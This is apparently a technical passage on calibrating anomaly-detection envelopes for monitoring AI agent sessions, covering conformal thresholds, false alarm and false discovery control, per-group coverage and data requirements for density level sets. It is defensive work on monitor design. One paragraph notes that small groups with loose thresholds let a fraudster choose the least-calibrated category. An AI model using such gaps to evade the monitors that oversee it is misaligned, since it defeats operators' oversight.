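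Even so, the 999 calibration sessions guarantee the shop 98.4% coverage with 95% confidence, while the histogram rule could guarantee only 73% using all 20,000 sessions and three features. The 98.4% figure relies on the exact distribution. Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, also gives a simpler bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2m) to the miss rate. For the shop, this adds 3.9 percentage points and lowers the guarantee to 95.1%.

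An operator who wants 99% coverage with 95% confidence, and not just on average, has to move the threshold up. Let j be the number of calibration sessions left outside. The coverage is below 1 − α only if at most j of the m calibration sessions come from the most unusual share α of normal behavior. The operator therefore looks for the largest j with

Pr( Binomial(m, α) ≤ j ) ≤ δ

For m = 999, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, j is 4, so the threshold moves from the tenth-largest score to the fifth-largest, and the average miss rate drops to 0.5%. For refund amounts alone, this raises the envelope's upper limit from about $184 to about $212.

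Statisticians have studied such regions since the 1940s under the name tolerance regions. With a stated confidence, a tolerance region contains at least a stated share of the population. Hulsman traces them to Wilks, who in 1941 built intervals between two ranked observations and found that their coverage does not depend on the population's distribution. Wald extended the idea to several dimensions in 1943, and Tukey extended it to general shapes in 1947. Vovk showed that split conformal calibration amounts to applying Wilks's method to the scores.

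The Beta distribution applies to a rank fixed in advance, but operators often prefer to look at the scores first and then adjust the threshold until the number of alarms seems tolerable. Bates and colleagues derive an upper bound on the false alarm rate for this case. It holds at every threshold at once, again with probability 1 − δ, but at any single threshold it is looser than the bound for a rank fixed in advance.

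Checking the coverage on further sessions adds more noise. If the shop tests its envelope on 1,000 new normal sessions, Hulsman's formula gives a mean of 10 alarms with a standard deviation of 4.4, so 15 alarms on the first day would not show that anything is wrong.

### The smallest usable calibration sample

The strictest finite threshold is the largest calibration score. Its coverage is below 1 − α only if all m calibration sessions miss the most unusual share α, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To claim 99.9% coverage with 95% confidence, the operator needs

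0.999ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ 2,995

A sample of m calibration scores is too small to calibrate a miss rate below 1/(m + 1). The threshold would have to be the score of rank m + 1, which doesn't exist, so by convention it is set to infinity. The envelope then covers the whole space and never raises an alarm. The table gives the smallest calibration samples for both kinds of guarantee.

| Miss rate α | Fewest sessions, guarantee on average | Fewest sessions, 95% confidence |
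|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

At these minimum sizes, a single session sets the threshold, which makes the envelope unstable. The largest of 2,995 refund amounts averages about 343 dollars, with a standard deviation of 51, although the 99.9% set ends at 276. An undetected fraud among the calibration sessions could raise the threshold much further. With about 9,150 sessions, the fifth-largest amount supports the same claim and averages 305 dollars, with a standard deviation of 19. Up to four extreme frauds in the sample could not raise this threshold to their own level.

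*agentnorm*, a Python package for monitoring agents, warns users when their sample is too small. It runs five detectors on each session, for such things as unusually large results and unfamiliar tools, and divides a 1% false alarm budget equally among them, or 0.2% each. Its quickstart example leaves 75 sessions for calibration. The package warns that a 0.2% quantile needs at least 500, that it will use the largest observed value instead, and that the true false alarm rate will exceed the budget. By the rank argument, normal sessions exceed the largest of 75 calibration scores at an average rate of up to 1/76, or 1.3%. The five detectors together can therefore flag up to 6.6% of normal sessions on average.

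### Many sessions and many checks

A correct envelope still produces many false alarms when applied to many sessions. With a million normal sessions a day and α = 0.001, the operator should expect 1,000 false alarms a day. More calibration data would make that number more predictable but would not reduce it.

An operator needs a very high threshold to go a whole day without a false alarm. Suppose the shop wants a 95% chance that the next 1,000 normal sessions all pass. If it sets the threshold at the largest of m calibration scores, the new sessions all pass when the largest of the m + 1,000 scores is a calibration score. This has probability m/(m + 1,000), which reaches 95% at m = 19,000, nearly all the sessions the shop has on record.

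The same arithmetic applies within a session if a monitor checks every step. With 50 independent checks at a 1% false alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

so the monitor flags about 39% of normal sessions. Real checks are rarely independent. If unusual steps come in clusters, fewer sessions are affected, but the operator can't tell how many from the step-level rate alone. It allows anything from 1% of sessions to 50%.

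Step-level calibration is also a problem because the steps within a session are not exchangeable. The refund agent usually starts by reading the request and ends by sending a confirmation, and every step in between depends on what it has already written and received. Long sessions also supply a disproportionate share of the step scores. If 900 calibration sessions have 5 steps each and 100 have 45, the long sessions make up a tenth of the sample but provide half of the scores.

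Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calibrate in this way in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*. Their method, OAT, looks for the steps that caused a session to fail. It learns from successful sessions how a language model's internal activations develop from step to step, and scores each step by its distance from the predicted path. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the pooled scores of all steps in held-out successful sessions. Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, although the paper describes it as free of assumptions about the data distribution. Exchangeability may not hold here, because the sound steps of a failed session may come after an error, and such steps are scarce in successful sessions. The rank argument therefore does not guarantee the threshold's false alarm rate, though the threshold may still work well in practice.

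An operator can restore the guarantee by reducing each session to one number, such as its highest step score, and calibrating on that number. The monitor can still raise an alarm during a session, as soon as one step crosses the threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does something similar for robots, using the average score of successful runs at each moment and the typical spread around it to calibrate a band that a whole run must stay within. If old and new runs are exchangeable, at most a share α of successful runs raises any alarm. This limit holds only approximately for tasks absent from the calibration data, and it can fail when the agent or its users change over time.

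Operators may also test the monitor repeatedly, for example by checking after every session whether the alarm rate has risen above its usual level. *agentnorm*'s documentation reports simulations with a constant alarm rate of 1%. An ordinary 5% significance test, repeated after each of 10,000 sessions, wrongly reported an increase in 35% of the simulated histories. The same test used once at the end did so in 4%. The package also offers a sequential test that works like a bet against the normal rate. As long as the rate has not risen, the bettor's money does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the stake is at most 5%. This test wrongly reported an increase in 3% of histories, but it was slower to detect real ones. When the rate doubled after 1,000 sessions, detection typically took another 1,460 sessions, compared with 781 for the repeated ordinary test.

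### Controlling the share of false alarms

With a fixed α, the number of false alarms depends only on the number of normal sessions. On a day with no fraud, all of the shop's ten or so alarms are false. An operator with few reviewers may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of normal sessions among those flagged.

The first step is to give each new session a conformal p-value:

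p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one)/(m + 1)

A normal session has p ≤ α with probability at most α, so flagging every session with p ≤ α gives the same envelope as before. For a batch of K sessions, the operator can instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest j for which the jth smallest p-value is at most qj/K and flags the j sessions with the smallest p-values. The threshold becomes more lenient as more sessions look unusual.

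This keeps the false discovery rate at or below q if the p-values of normal sessions are independent. Conformal p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration sample. If the scores in that sample happen to be low, every new session looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values are positively dependent in a way that keeps the procedure valid.

Other standard tests are less robust. Fisher's method combines all the p-values in a batch to test whether the batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new sessions as calibration sessions, Fisher's test at a nominal 5% level raises a false alarm about 20% of the time.

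False discovery control also needs a large calibration sample. Suppose the shop reviews 1,000 sessions each evening with q = 0.1 and m = 999. To flag j sessions, the procedure needs the jth smallest p-value to be at most j/10,000. No p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure flags either at least ten sessions or none. To flag a single fraud, the shop needs at least 9,999 calibration sessions. The procedure also has to wait for the whole batch, so it suits an evening review better than blocking a refund in progress.

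The bound is again an average over calibration samples. On days without misbehavior, it means the procedure flags something with probability at most q. Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration samples, though using them can mean detecting fewer outliers. *GridAnchor* (2026) applies conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to claims that AI agents make when managing electricity grids, with separate calibration for different classes of claim.

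### Coverage for each group of sessions

Coverage can differ greatly between groups of sessions, even when it is high over all sessions. If 1% of the shop's sessions come from business customers with unusually large refunds, an envelope that flags all of these sessions and no others still has exactly 99% coverage. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women.

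Vovk also measured the effect on a spam filter calibrated on 999 messages. For each message, the filter gave a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one 95% of the time. Averaged over eight random splits of the data, the error rate was 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for ordinary email and 9.06% for spam. When Vovk calibrated the two classes separately, the rates were 5.10% and 5.15%.

An agent's operator can also give each customer group or task type its own threshold. The rank argument then applies within each group, as long as the operator defines the groups before looking at the calibration scores. At α = 0.01, each group needs at least 99 calibration sessions to have a finite threshold. If the shop divides its 999 sessions equally among 20 task types, each has about 50, so all 20 thresholds are infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. Vovk suggests keeping groups above about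 100 members. But at α = 0.01, the threshold for a group of 100 is its largest calibration score, and the true miss rate exceeds 2.9% in about one in twenty calibration samples.

Small groups with loose thresholds are also a security weakness if customers can influence which group a session belongs to. A fraudster who can choose the stated reason for a refund could pick the one with the fewest past sessions. The operator can avoid this by merging rare groups before calibration, but then loses the separate coverage guarantee for each of them.

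Splitting ever more finely cannot lead to coverage for every individual case. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees coverage at every value of a continuous feature, whatever the distribution, must give uselessly large regions. If the shop wanted 99% coverage of session durations at each exact order value, the range of allowed durations would be infinite with probability at least 99%. This is because the record almost never contains another order of exactly the same value, so nothing in it rules out far longer sessions at that value.

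The shop can instead divide order values into bands. Its 999 calibration sessions are enough for three bands of 333 sessions, each with 99% coverage at 95% confidence if the band's threshold is its largest score. The 95% confidence applies to each band separately, and the chance that all three reach 99% coverage is about 90%.

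## How much data does a tight envelope need in many dimensions?

Calibration on held-out sessions guarantees an envelope's coverage in any number of dimensions, but the envelope can be much larger than necessary. Its size depends on how well the score follows the true density near the edge of the set, and learning that edge takes far more data with each feature the operator adds. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, halving the volume of the region where the envelope and the ideal set differ takes 16 times as many sessions with two features and 4,096 times as many with ten.

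### Smoothness, margin and the kernel estimator

These figures come from a theorem by Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*. They fix a level λ and use n independent draws to estimate the density level set L, where the density f exceeds λ. They don't address how to choose λ, so an operator who starts from a miss rate α also has to estimate λ.

The smoothness exponent β limits how abruptly the density can change near the level. For β up to 1, the condition is

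|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·‖x − y‖^β

for neighboring points x and y, where f(x) is close to λ. With β = 1 the density may have kinks, but its slope stays bounded. For β above 1 the density must also have derivatives, and a polynomial must approximate it around each such point with an error of at most C·‖x − y‖^β. Where the density is far from λ, Rigollet and Vert accept almost any roughness, because there it is enough to know whether the density is above or below the level. This weakens the objection that estimating a density means solving a harder problem than necessary.

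The margin exponent γ limits how much of the space has a density close to the level:

μ{ x : 0 < |f(x) − λ| < ε } ≤ c·ε^γ  for all small ε

An estimator can easily put points where the density is close to λ on the wrong side of the boundary. In the shop's refund example, the 99% set ends at 184 dollars. The density is within 10% of λ on a stretch of about 8 dollars around that edge, and within 1% on a stretch of 0.8 dollars. The width shrinks in proportion to ε, so γ = 1, which Rigollet and Vert call a standard case. If the density leveled off as it approached λ, the stretch would be wider and γ smaller. The theorem also requires the density to be bounded.

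The envelope is the region where a kernel density estimate exceeds λ. With bumps K of width h, the estimate is

f̂(x) = (1/(n·h^d)) · Σ K((Xᵢ − x)/h)

A wide bump blurs the density, which causes an error of order h^β. A narrow bump averages over few sessions, which causes a random error of order 1/√(n·h^d). The two are in balance at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), and the typical error of the density estimate is then

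η = n^(−β/(2β+d))

The number of features is the exponent d in h^d. Suppose 20,000 sessions are spread evenly over a space in which every feature runs from 0 to 1. With two features, a square with sides of 0.2 contains about 800 sessions. With ten features, a cube with the same sides almost certainly contains none, and it would need sides of about 0.72 to contain 800. An average over such a large cube is a poor estimate for any particular kind of session.

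### Two measures of error

Write G for the estimated envelope and G△L for the points that belong to only one of the two sets. One error measure is the mismatched volume, μ(G△L). The other is the excess-mass error, which weights each mismatched point by how far its density is from the level:

∫ |f − λ| dμ, taken over G△L

This equals how far the excess mass of G, P(G) − λ·μ(G), falls below the best possible value. The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose the shop's refund envelope leaves out refunds from 180 to 184 dollars, just below the edge, and instead includes those from 184 to 188 dollars. The mismatched volume is 8 dollars, but the excess-mass error is only 0.0001, because refunds on either side of the edge are almost equally common.

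Both rates follow from η. The estimator mostly misplaces points whose density is within about η of λ. By the margin condition their volume is at most of order η^γ, and each contributes at most about η to the excess-mass error. Averaged over possible records, this gives

excess-mass error ≤ C·n^(−(1+γ)β/(2β+d))

mismatched volume ≤ C·(n/log n)^(−γβ/(2β+d))

The logarithm comes from handling flat parts of the density. If session durations are spread evenly between 30 and 60 seconds, their density is exactly 1/30 per second throughout that range, so it never exceeds the level λ = 1/30. But a density estimate that is slightly too high everywhere would place the whole range above λ. Rigollet and Vert avoid this by raising the threshold above λ by an amount of order η·√(log n). The excess-mass error needs no such correction because points with density exactly λ contribute nothing to it.

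The excess-mass error matters more for an envelope's tightness. Let M be the minimum-volume set with the same coverage as G, and let λ be its level. The coverages cancel, so the excess-mass error is λ times the unnecessary volume, μ(G) − μ(M). The unnecessary volume of an envelope with correct coverage should therefore shrink at the faster of the two rates. The theorem doesn't strictly prove this for a calibrated envelope, because it assumes λ is fixed in advance, while calibration sets the threshold from data. The mismatched volume matters to an operator who cares which sessions raise an alarm, since one envelope can include a refund of 186 dollars that another of equal volume and coverage excludes.

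### Why no estimator can do better in the worst case

Rigollet and Vert also prove lower bounds with the same exponents, provided that γβ ≤ 1. For every estimator and every n, some density that satisfies the conditions produces an average error of at least a constant times the rate above. A better method can improve the constant, but no method can improve the exponent for all such densities.

The proof starts from a density equal to λ across the unit cube and places balls of radius 1/q on a regular grid. It raises the density by about q^(−β) in some balls and lowers it by the same amount in an equal number of others. The level set consists of the raised balls, so an estimator has to tell them from the lowered ones, but the changes in density are too small for any estimator to do this reliably.

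Up to constants, a ball contains n/q^d sessions. This count varies by about √(n/q^d) by chance, while the bump changes it by (n/q^d)·q^(−β). The bump can't be distinguished from chance variation once q reaches about n^(1/(2β+d)). The margin condition allows about q^(d−γβ) such balls, each with a volume of about q^(−d). Their total volume is q^(−γβ), or n^(−γβ/(2β+d)), and any estimator misclassifies a fixed share of it. Multiplying by the height of the bumps gives the rate for the excess-mass error. With ten features, 20,000 sessions and β = 1, n^(1/(2β+d)) is only about 2.3, so bumps that span a large part of each feature's range can go undetected.

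This result concerns the least favorable density, which may differ for each n. The shop's own density may be much easier to learn. Patschkowski and Rohde (2016) acknowledge in *Adaptation to Lowest Density Regions with Application to Support Recovery* that the minimax approach, which judges an estimator by its worst case, is often considered quite pessimistic. The densities in the proof also equal exactly λ over most of the cube, which seems unlikely for real sessions.

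The problem is hard even without the flat parts. *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN* (Jiang, 2017) assumes that the density falls off steadily outside the set, and measures the error by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from a point in either set to the other set. If the density falls in proportion to the distance from the edge, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN achieves a rate of n^(−1/(d+2)) up to logarithms. This again matches known lower bounds, and Rigollet and Vert obtain the same rate for the mismatched volume with β = γ = 1.

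### How much data it takes to halve the error

An operator can use these rates to calculate how many times as many sessions it takes to halve the present error, but not how many sessions a given accuracy requires, because the constants are unknown. With β = γ = 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the mismatched volume shrinks like n^(−1/(d+2)), so halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as much data. The excess-mass error shrinks like n^(−2/(d+2)), so halving it takes 2^((d+2)/2) times as much.

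| Features d | Halving the excess-mass error | Halving the mismatched volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times the data | 16 times |
| 3 | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 50 | 67 million times | 4.5 × 10^15 times |

The row for d = 2 applies to the shop because its envelope consists of slices in the plane of dollars and seconds. The shop would need 320,000 sessions instead of 20,000 to halve the mismatched volume.

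Scott and Nowak obtain a different rate, (log n/n)^(1/d), with a penalized rule that builds its regions from decision trees. Halving their error takes 2^d times the data if logarithms are ignored, which is 4 times for two features and 1,024 times for ten. They assume that the density is bounded and that the edge of the minimum-volume set is regular, meaning that if a grid divides each feature into m parts, the edge crosses at most a constant times m^(d−1) of the m^d cells, as an ordinary curve or surface does. They do not require the density to be smooth, so it may jump at the edge, which Rigollet and Vert's conditions exclude.

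The two rates also apply to different kinds of error. Scott and Nowak use the sum of excess volume and missing coverage, which barely changes when an envelope swaps one strip near the edge for another. In the refund example with 8 mismatched dollars, the envelope has no excess length, and its coverage is only 0.01 percentage points too low. A density with β = γ = 1 and no flat part at λ also satisfies Scott and Nowak's edge condition. In every cell that the edge crosses, the density is within a constant times 1/m of λ, so by the margin condition these cells have a total volume of order 1/m, and there can be only about m^(d−1) of them. Both rates therefore hold for such densities, each for its own kind of error. Scott and Nowak expected n^(−1/d) to be the best possible rate under their own assumptions, but did not prove it.

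### Conditions that reduce the cost

In theory, greater smoothness greatly reduces the amount of data needed. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the kernel estimator's mismatched volume shrinks like n^(−2/(d+4)). Halving it then takes 128 times the data for ten features, instead of 4,096 times, and 134 million times the data for 50 features. The matching lower bound doesn't cover this case, since γβ is 2. However, an operator cannot confirm the value of β, because the recorded sessions can't reveal roughness on a scale finer than the spacing between them.

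A sharp crossing of the level reduces the data needed only modestly. A large γ means that few points have a density near λ, but a smooth density cannot cross a level very sharply. Rigollet and Vert show that γ·min(β, 1) can exceed 1 only in degenerate cases, where the level set or its complement contains no ball of any size. Outside those cases, if γ is above 1, β must be at most 1/γ, and the mismatched volume shrinks at best like n^(−1/(2β+d)). Even in the limit of a very sharp crossing, halving that volume takes 2^d times the data instead of 2^(d+2), a saving of a factor of four. A gentle crossing has a much larger effect. With ten features, β = 1 and γ = 1/2, halving the volume takes almost 17 million times the data, instead of 4,096 times.

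Very high coverage targets may need somewhat less data, because random error in a density estimate is smaller where the density is low. For the extreme case of estimating the whole region where the density is positive, Patschkowski and Rohde find a rate of n^(−γβ/(β+d)), up to logarithms. With β = γ = 1, halving the mismatched volume takes 2^(d+1) times as much data, which is half the factor for a level set.

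Irrelevant features need not slow the rate of convergence. Scott and Nowak call a feature relevant if changing it alone changes the density. If only d′ of the d features are relevant, and d′ is at least 2, their rule's error shrinks at the rate (log n/n)^(1/d′), and the rule doesn't need d′ or a list of the relevant features as input. Its trees repeatedly cut a region in half along one feature, and the penalty discourages cuts that don't save enough volume, including cuts along irrelevant features. If three of 50 features are relevant, halving the error takes 8 times as much data instead of 10^15 times as much.

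Few measurements of an agent's sessions are irrelevant in this sense, though. The density must not depend on the feature, so the feature's values have to be spread evenly over their whole range, whatever values the other features take. The last two digits of an order number would probably qualify. Session duration would not, because most sessions have similar durations. A second copy of the duration, in milliseconds, would not qualify either. It adds no information, but the density depends strongly on it because only one value of the copy is possible for a given duration.

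### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Redundant features such as the copied duration put the data on a surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The number of directions in which the data vary is their intrinsic dimension. Jiang claims to give the first analysis of level-set estimation on manifolds. If the density falls off in proportion to distance, the rate is n^(−1/(d′+2)) up to logarithms, where d′ is the intrinsic dimension. The method can estimate d′ from the data. *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (2019) has a similar result for estimating the density at a point, but the surface must also be smooth. The rate then depends on whichever is rougher, the surface or the density.

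Cholaquidis, Fraiman and Moreno (2020), in *Level set and density estimation on manifolds*, prove that a kernel estimate of the level set converges to the true one when d′ is known. In their simulations with three intrinsic dimensions, going from 1,000 to 20,000 points reduced the average Hausdorff distance from 0.339 to 0.191, or by 44%. It would fall by 45% at a rate of n^(−1/5). The close match may be partly luck, but the simulations illustrate how slowly the error falls even in three dimensions.

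The estimator has to account for the surface. An ordinary kernel estimate divides by h^d, where d is the full number of features, and *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (2025) points out that this gives no meaningful distribution when the intrinsic dimension is much smaller. A version that uses the intrinsic dimension converges, even on sets less regular than a smooth manifold. Sparse data, in which most features are zero, are one natural case, and counts of how often an agent used each of 100 tools would often be sparse.

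These theorems require the data to lie exactly on the surface, and they measure volume along it. Such a surface has zero volume in the full space. Real sessions would lie only near a surface, so an operator has to give the envelope some thickness, and the rates above don't determine how much.

### The intrinsic dimension of language-model representations

An operator could represent a session by the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes the text. Several recent studies estimate that the intrinsic dimension of these representations is far lower than their full dimension. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak values of about 19 to 22 for six models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds a range of 5 to 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of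 different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports estimates that peak in the middle layers and are orders of magnitude below the full dimension of more than 3,500.

The reduction is enormous, but a tight envelope can still require a lot of data. With β = γ = 1, halving the mismatched volume takes 128 times the data at an intrinsic dimension of 5, about 4 million times at 20 and about a trillion times at 38. Halving the excess-mass error at the same dimensions takes about 11, 2,048 and a million times the data.

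Estimates of intrinsic dimension may not be reliable, because they typically come from distances between neighbors in a sample. On a surface of dimension d′, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbors by about 2^d′, so the ratio of the distances to a near and a farther neighbor gives an estimate of d′. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show how much these estimates depend on the sample. In one model, nouns appeared to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions, but the noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples per word, prepositions appeared to have the higher dimension.

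Osman and colleagues traced the effect to clusters. Examples of the same word lie close together, so an estimator that uses few neighbors measures the variation within one word, while one that uses many also measures the differences between words. With 10,000 examples and 128 neighbors, the estimator begins to measure those differences when the examples cover about 78 different words. Sessions could well cluster by task type in the same way, and the estimate would then depend on how many sessions of each type the record contains. Osman and colleagues also cite Schulte and Rügamer (2026), who found that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes that other measures of dimension count different things and need not agree with intrinsic dimension.

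All these measurements concern words and short texts rather than whole agent sessions. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for testing whether an agent has changed, summarizes each session in 14 numbers, such as tool use, number of steps and errors. A sample-size calculation in the paper treats an effective dimension of 3 to 8 as typical. This figure counts the main straight-line directions of variation, so the intrinsic dimension could be lower if the sessions lie near a curved surface. Halving the mismatched volume takes 32 times the data at 3 dimensions and 1,024 times at 8.

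### Why the mismatch cannot be measured

An operator can measure an envelope's coverage with held-out sessions and its volume with random points or a direct calculation. The mismatched volume, which measures how far the envelope is from the ideal set, also depends on where the ideal set lies, which nobody knows. Scott and Nowak note that there is no known way to estimate the mismatched volume from samples alone, and credit the point to *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005).

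The difficulty comes from the hidden bumps. Two densities can be identical except in one small ball, where the first is slightly above λ and the second slightly below. Records drawn from the two look practically the same, but only the first density's ideal set includes the ball. Any given envelope therefore has a different mismatch in each case, and no calculation on the record can give the correct mismatch for both.

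Steinwart and colleagues propose a substitute score, the error rate in telling recorded sessions from artificial points drawn from μ. An operator can use it to compare two envelopes, but not to tell how far the better one is from the best possible. Scott and Nowak show that their own error measure and the mismatched volume go to zero together if the density is bounded and has no flat part at λ. This result applies only in the limit, so it doesn't show how large the mismatch is at 20,000 sessions.

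Another check is to fit the envelope on growing parts of the record and compare the volumes at equal coverage. If the volume is still falling, the envelope is not yet tight. A stable volume is weaker evidence that it is tight, because improvement can be slow. With ten features and β = γ = 1, doubling the data reduces the unnecessary volume by only 11%, so the volume can look almost stable while the envelope is still far too large.

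### What the sessions cost

Agent runs are expensive enough for these factors to matter. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a platform for comparing agents, reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or about $1.84 each. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), four leading agents had median costs of $0.44 to $2.47 per run on a benchmark of command-line tasks. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, lists costs of $166 to about $800 for 300 tasks, or roughly $0.55 to $2.70 per task.

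Costs vary much more widely across kinds of work. Bhardwaj puts complex runs on the most capable models at $5 to $15, but the 7,605 short trials in the same paper cost $227 in total, or 3 cents each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a 33-fold cost difference between agent configurations on identical tasks. Published figures can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reconstructed the cost of a 50-task evaluation as $41.76, while the published figure was $489.29. The difference came from the accounting for cached prompts, the repeated text that providers bill at a lower rate.

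If each session cost one dollar to generate, the shop's 20,000 sessions would cost $20,000. A record large enough to halve the unnecessary volume would cost $80,000 with two features, $1.3 million with ten and $41 million with twenty. Halving the mismatched volume would cost $320,000, $82 million and $84 billion for the same numbers of features. Even at 3 cents per session, halving the mismatched volume with ten features would cost about $2.5 million. The 299 calibration sessions that guarantee 99% coverage with 95% confidence would cost $299 at one dollar each, regardless of the number of features.

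An operator whose agent is already deployed doesn't have to buy these sessions, since, as Bhardwaj points out, reusing stored production traces requires no extra tokens. But the operator does have to wait for enough sessions to accumulate. At 1,000 normal sessions a day, the shop would need two more months to halve the unnecessary volume with two features, and about three and a half years with ten. Halving the mismatched volume with ten features would take 224 years, and the agent and its customers would have to behave the same way throughout.

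## Do simple shapes such as balls and ellipsoids reduce the cost?

The number of sessions needed grows exponentially with the number of features when the envelope must be about as small as the best region of any shape. If an operator instead asks for an envelope about as small as the best ball or ellipsoid with the required coverage, the number grows only polynomially, and the density doesn't have to be smooth. However, finding the best ball or ellipsoid is computationally hard even with plenty of data.

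### How much data the simpler goal requires

Scott and Nowak's guarantee already compares the estimate with the best region in a chosen family, and the number of sessions it requires depends on the family's VC dimension V. For balls, V is d + 1, according to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). For ellipsoids, V is d(d + 1)/2 + d, which is also how many numbers describe an ellipsoid (d for the center and the rest for the axes). With d = 100 features, V is 101 for balls and 5,150 for ellipsoids. The table shows how many sessions Scott and Nowak's bounds require for a coverage shortfall of 0.01 with 95% confidence.

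| Features d | Histogram, ten bins per feature | Balls | Ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 million | 100 million | 230 million |
| 10 | 140 trillion | 280 million | 1.8 billion |
| 100 | about 10^104 | 2.8 billion | 170 billion |

With three features, the histogram needs the least data because the VC bound has such a large constant. From ten features on, the simple shapes need far less. These are worst-case figures, so their growth matters more than the totals. When the number of features is large, doubling it roughly doubles the number of sessions needed for balls and quadruples it for ellipsoids. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many sessions, regardless of the number of features.

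Even quadratic growth can be too much when a representation has many features. If an operator used 4,096 internal activations of a language model as features, V for ellipsoids would be 8.4 million.

### Why a small error in radius matters

The best ball is the smallest one that contains, say, 99% of the recorded sessions. Finding it is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The smallest ball around all the sessions is easy to compute, but choosing which 1% to leave out is hard. With 20,000 sessions, there are about 10^485 ways to do that.

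A simple approximation considers only balls centered on a recorded session. Any two sessions in the best ball are at most two radii apart, so a ball centered on any one of them covers the same sessions with at most twice the radius. With d features, however, a ball's volume is proportional to the dth power of its radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by about 1,000 with ten features and by about 10^30 with 100. A radius only 10% too large multiplies the volume by 1.1^100, or about 13,800, with 100 features. Theorists therefore usually state guarantees for μ(G)^(1/d), which for a ball is proportional to the radius.

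### An algorithm that competes with the best ball

Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions*, give a polynomial-time algorithm with a better guarantee. From a number of sessions of order d²/s², drawn independently from any distribution, it finds with high probability a region G with coverage of at least 1 − α and

μ(G)^(1/d) ≤ (1 + C·d^(−1/2+o(1)) / (s(1 − α))) · μ(B)^(1/d)

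Here B is the smallest ball whose coverage is at least 1 − α + s plus a sampling error of order √(d²/n). The o(1) term vanishes as d grows. The coverage slack s must be below α, since no ball covers more than 100%. For a 99% target with s = 0.005 and ten features, d²/s² is 4 million.

The algorithm has four steps.

1. For every pair of sessions, draw a ball centered on one with the other on its surface, and discard the balls that contain too few sessions.
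2. In each remaining ball, find the directions in which its sessions vary most, and shrink the space by a factor of √d in those directions.
3. In the shrunken space, find the smallest ball around the sessions' mean that contains the required share.
4. Undo the shrinking, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid, and return the smallest ellipsoid found.

The algorithm uses the mean because the center of the best ball is hard to estimate. A few sessions on the surface can determine the center, and nobody knows in advance which sessions belong to the ball. The mean may lie far from the center, but most of the ball's sessions are nearly as close to the mean as to the center. If the best ball has radius R and its sessions have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, Chebyshev's inequality puts all but a share 1/t² of them within √(R² + t²σ²) of the mean. This distance is close to R when σ is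 small compared with R. The total variance inside a ball of radius R is at most R², so at most √d directions can have a variance above R²/√d, and step 2 shrinks only those. With 100 features, it shrinks at most ten directions by a factor of ten each. Undoing this multiplies the volume by up to 10^10, which is an increase of only 26% per dimension.

The result clearly improves how the error grows with d, but its constants are too large for a typical monitor. With the proof's constants, a 99% target and s = 0.005, the guarantee improves on the simple factor of two only beyond about 350,000 features. The algorithm may do much better on real sessions, but Gao and colleagues report no experiments. The algorithm also has to consider every pair of sessions, which means 400 million candidate balls for the shop.

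### Returning an actual ball

The algorithm returns an ellipsoid, even though its result is compared with the best ball, because allowing a different shape makes the problem easier. Gao and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return a ball whose radius is within a factor of 1 + d^(−c) of the best, for any fixed c > 0. The best known guarantee for a ball is a factor of about 1 + 1/log d, up to smaller terms.

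The proof turns a network into a set of points, one for each node, with connected nodes slightly closer together. A group of k nodes that are all connected to each other then fits into a slightly smaller ball than any other group of k. An algorithm that finds nearly the smallest ball could therefore find large fully connected groups, a standard NP-hard problem. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every record, but recorded sessions are unlikely to look like these points, so an algorithm could still do well on most records. If the sessions in the best ball vary about equally in all directions, a variant of the algorithm returns a ball whose volume is within a constant factor of the best in any dimension, though that constant can grow exponentially with 1/s.

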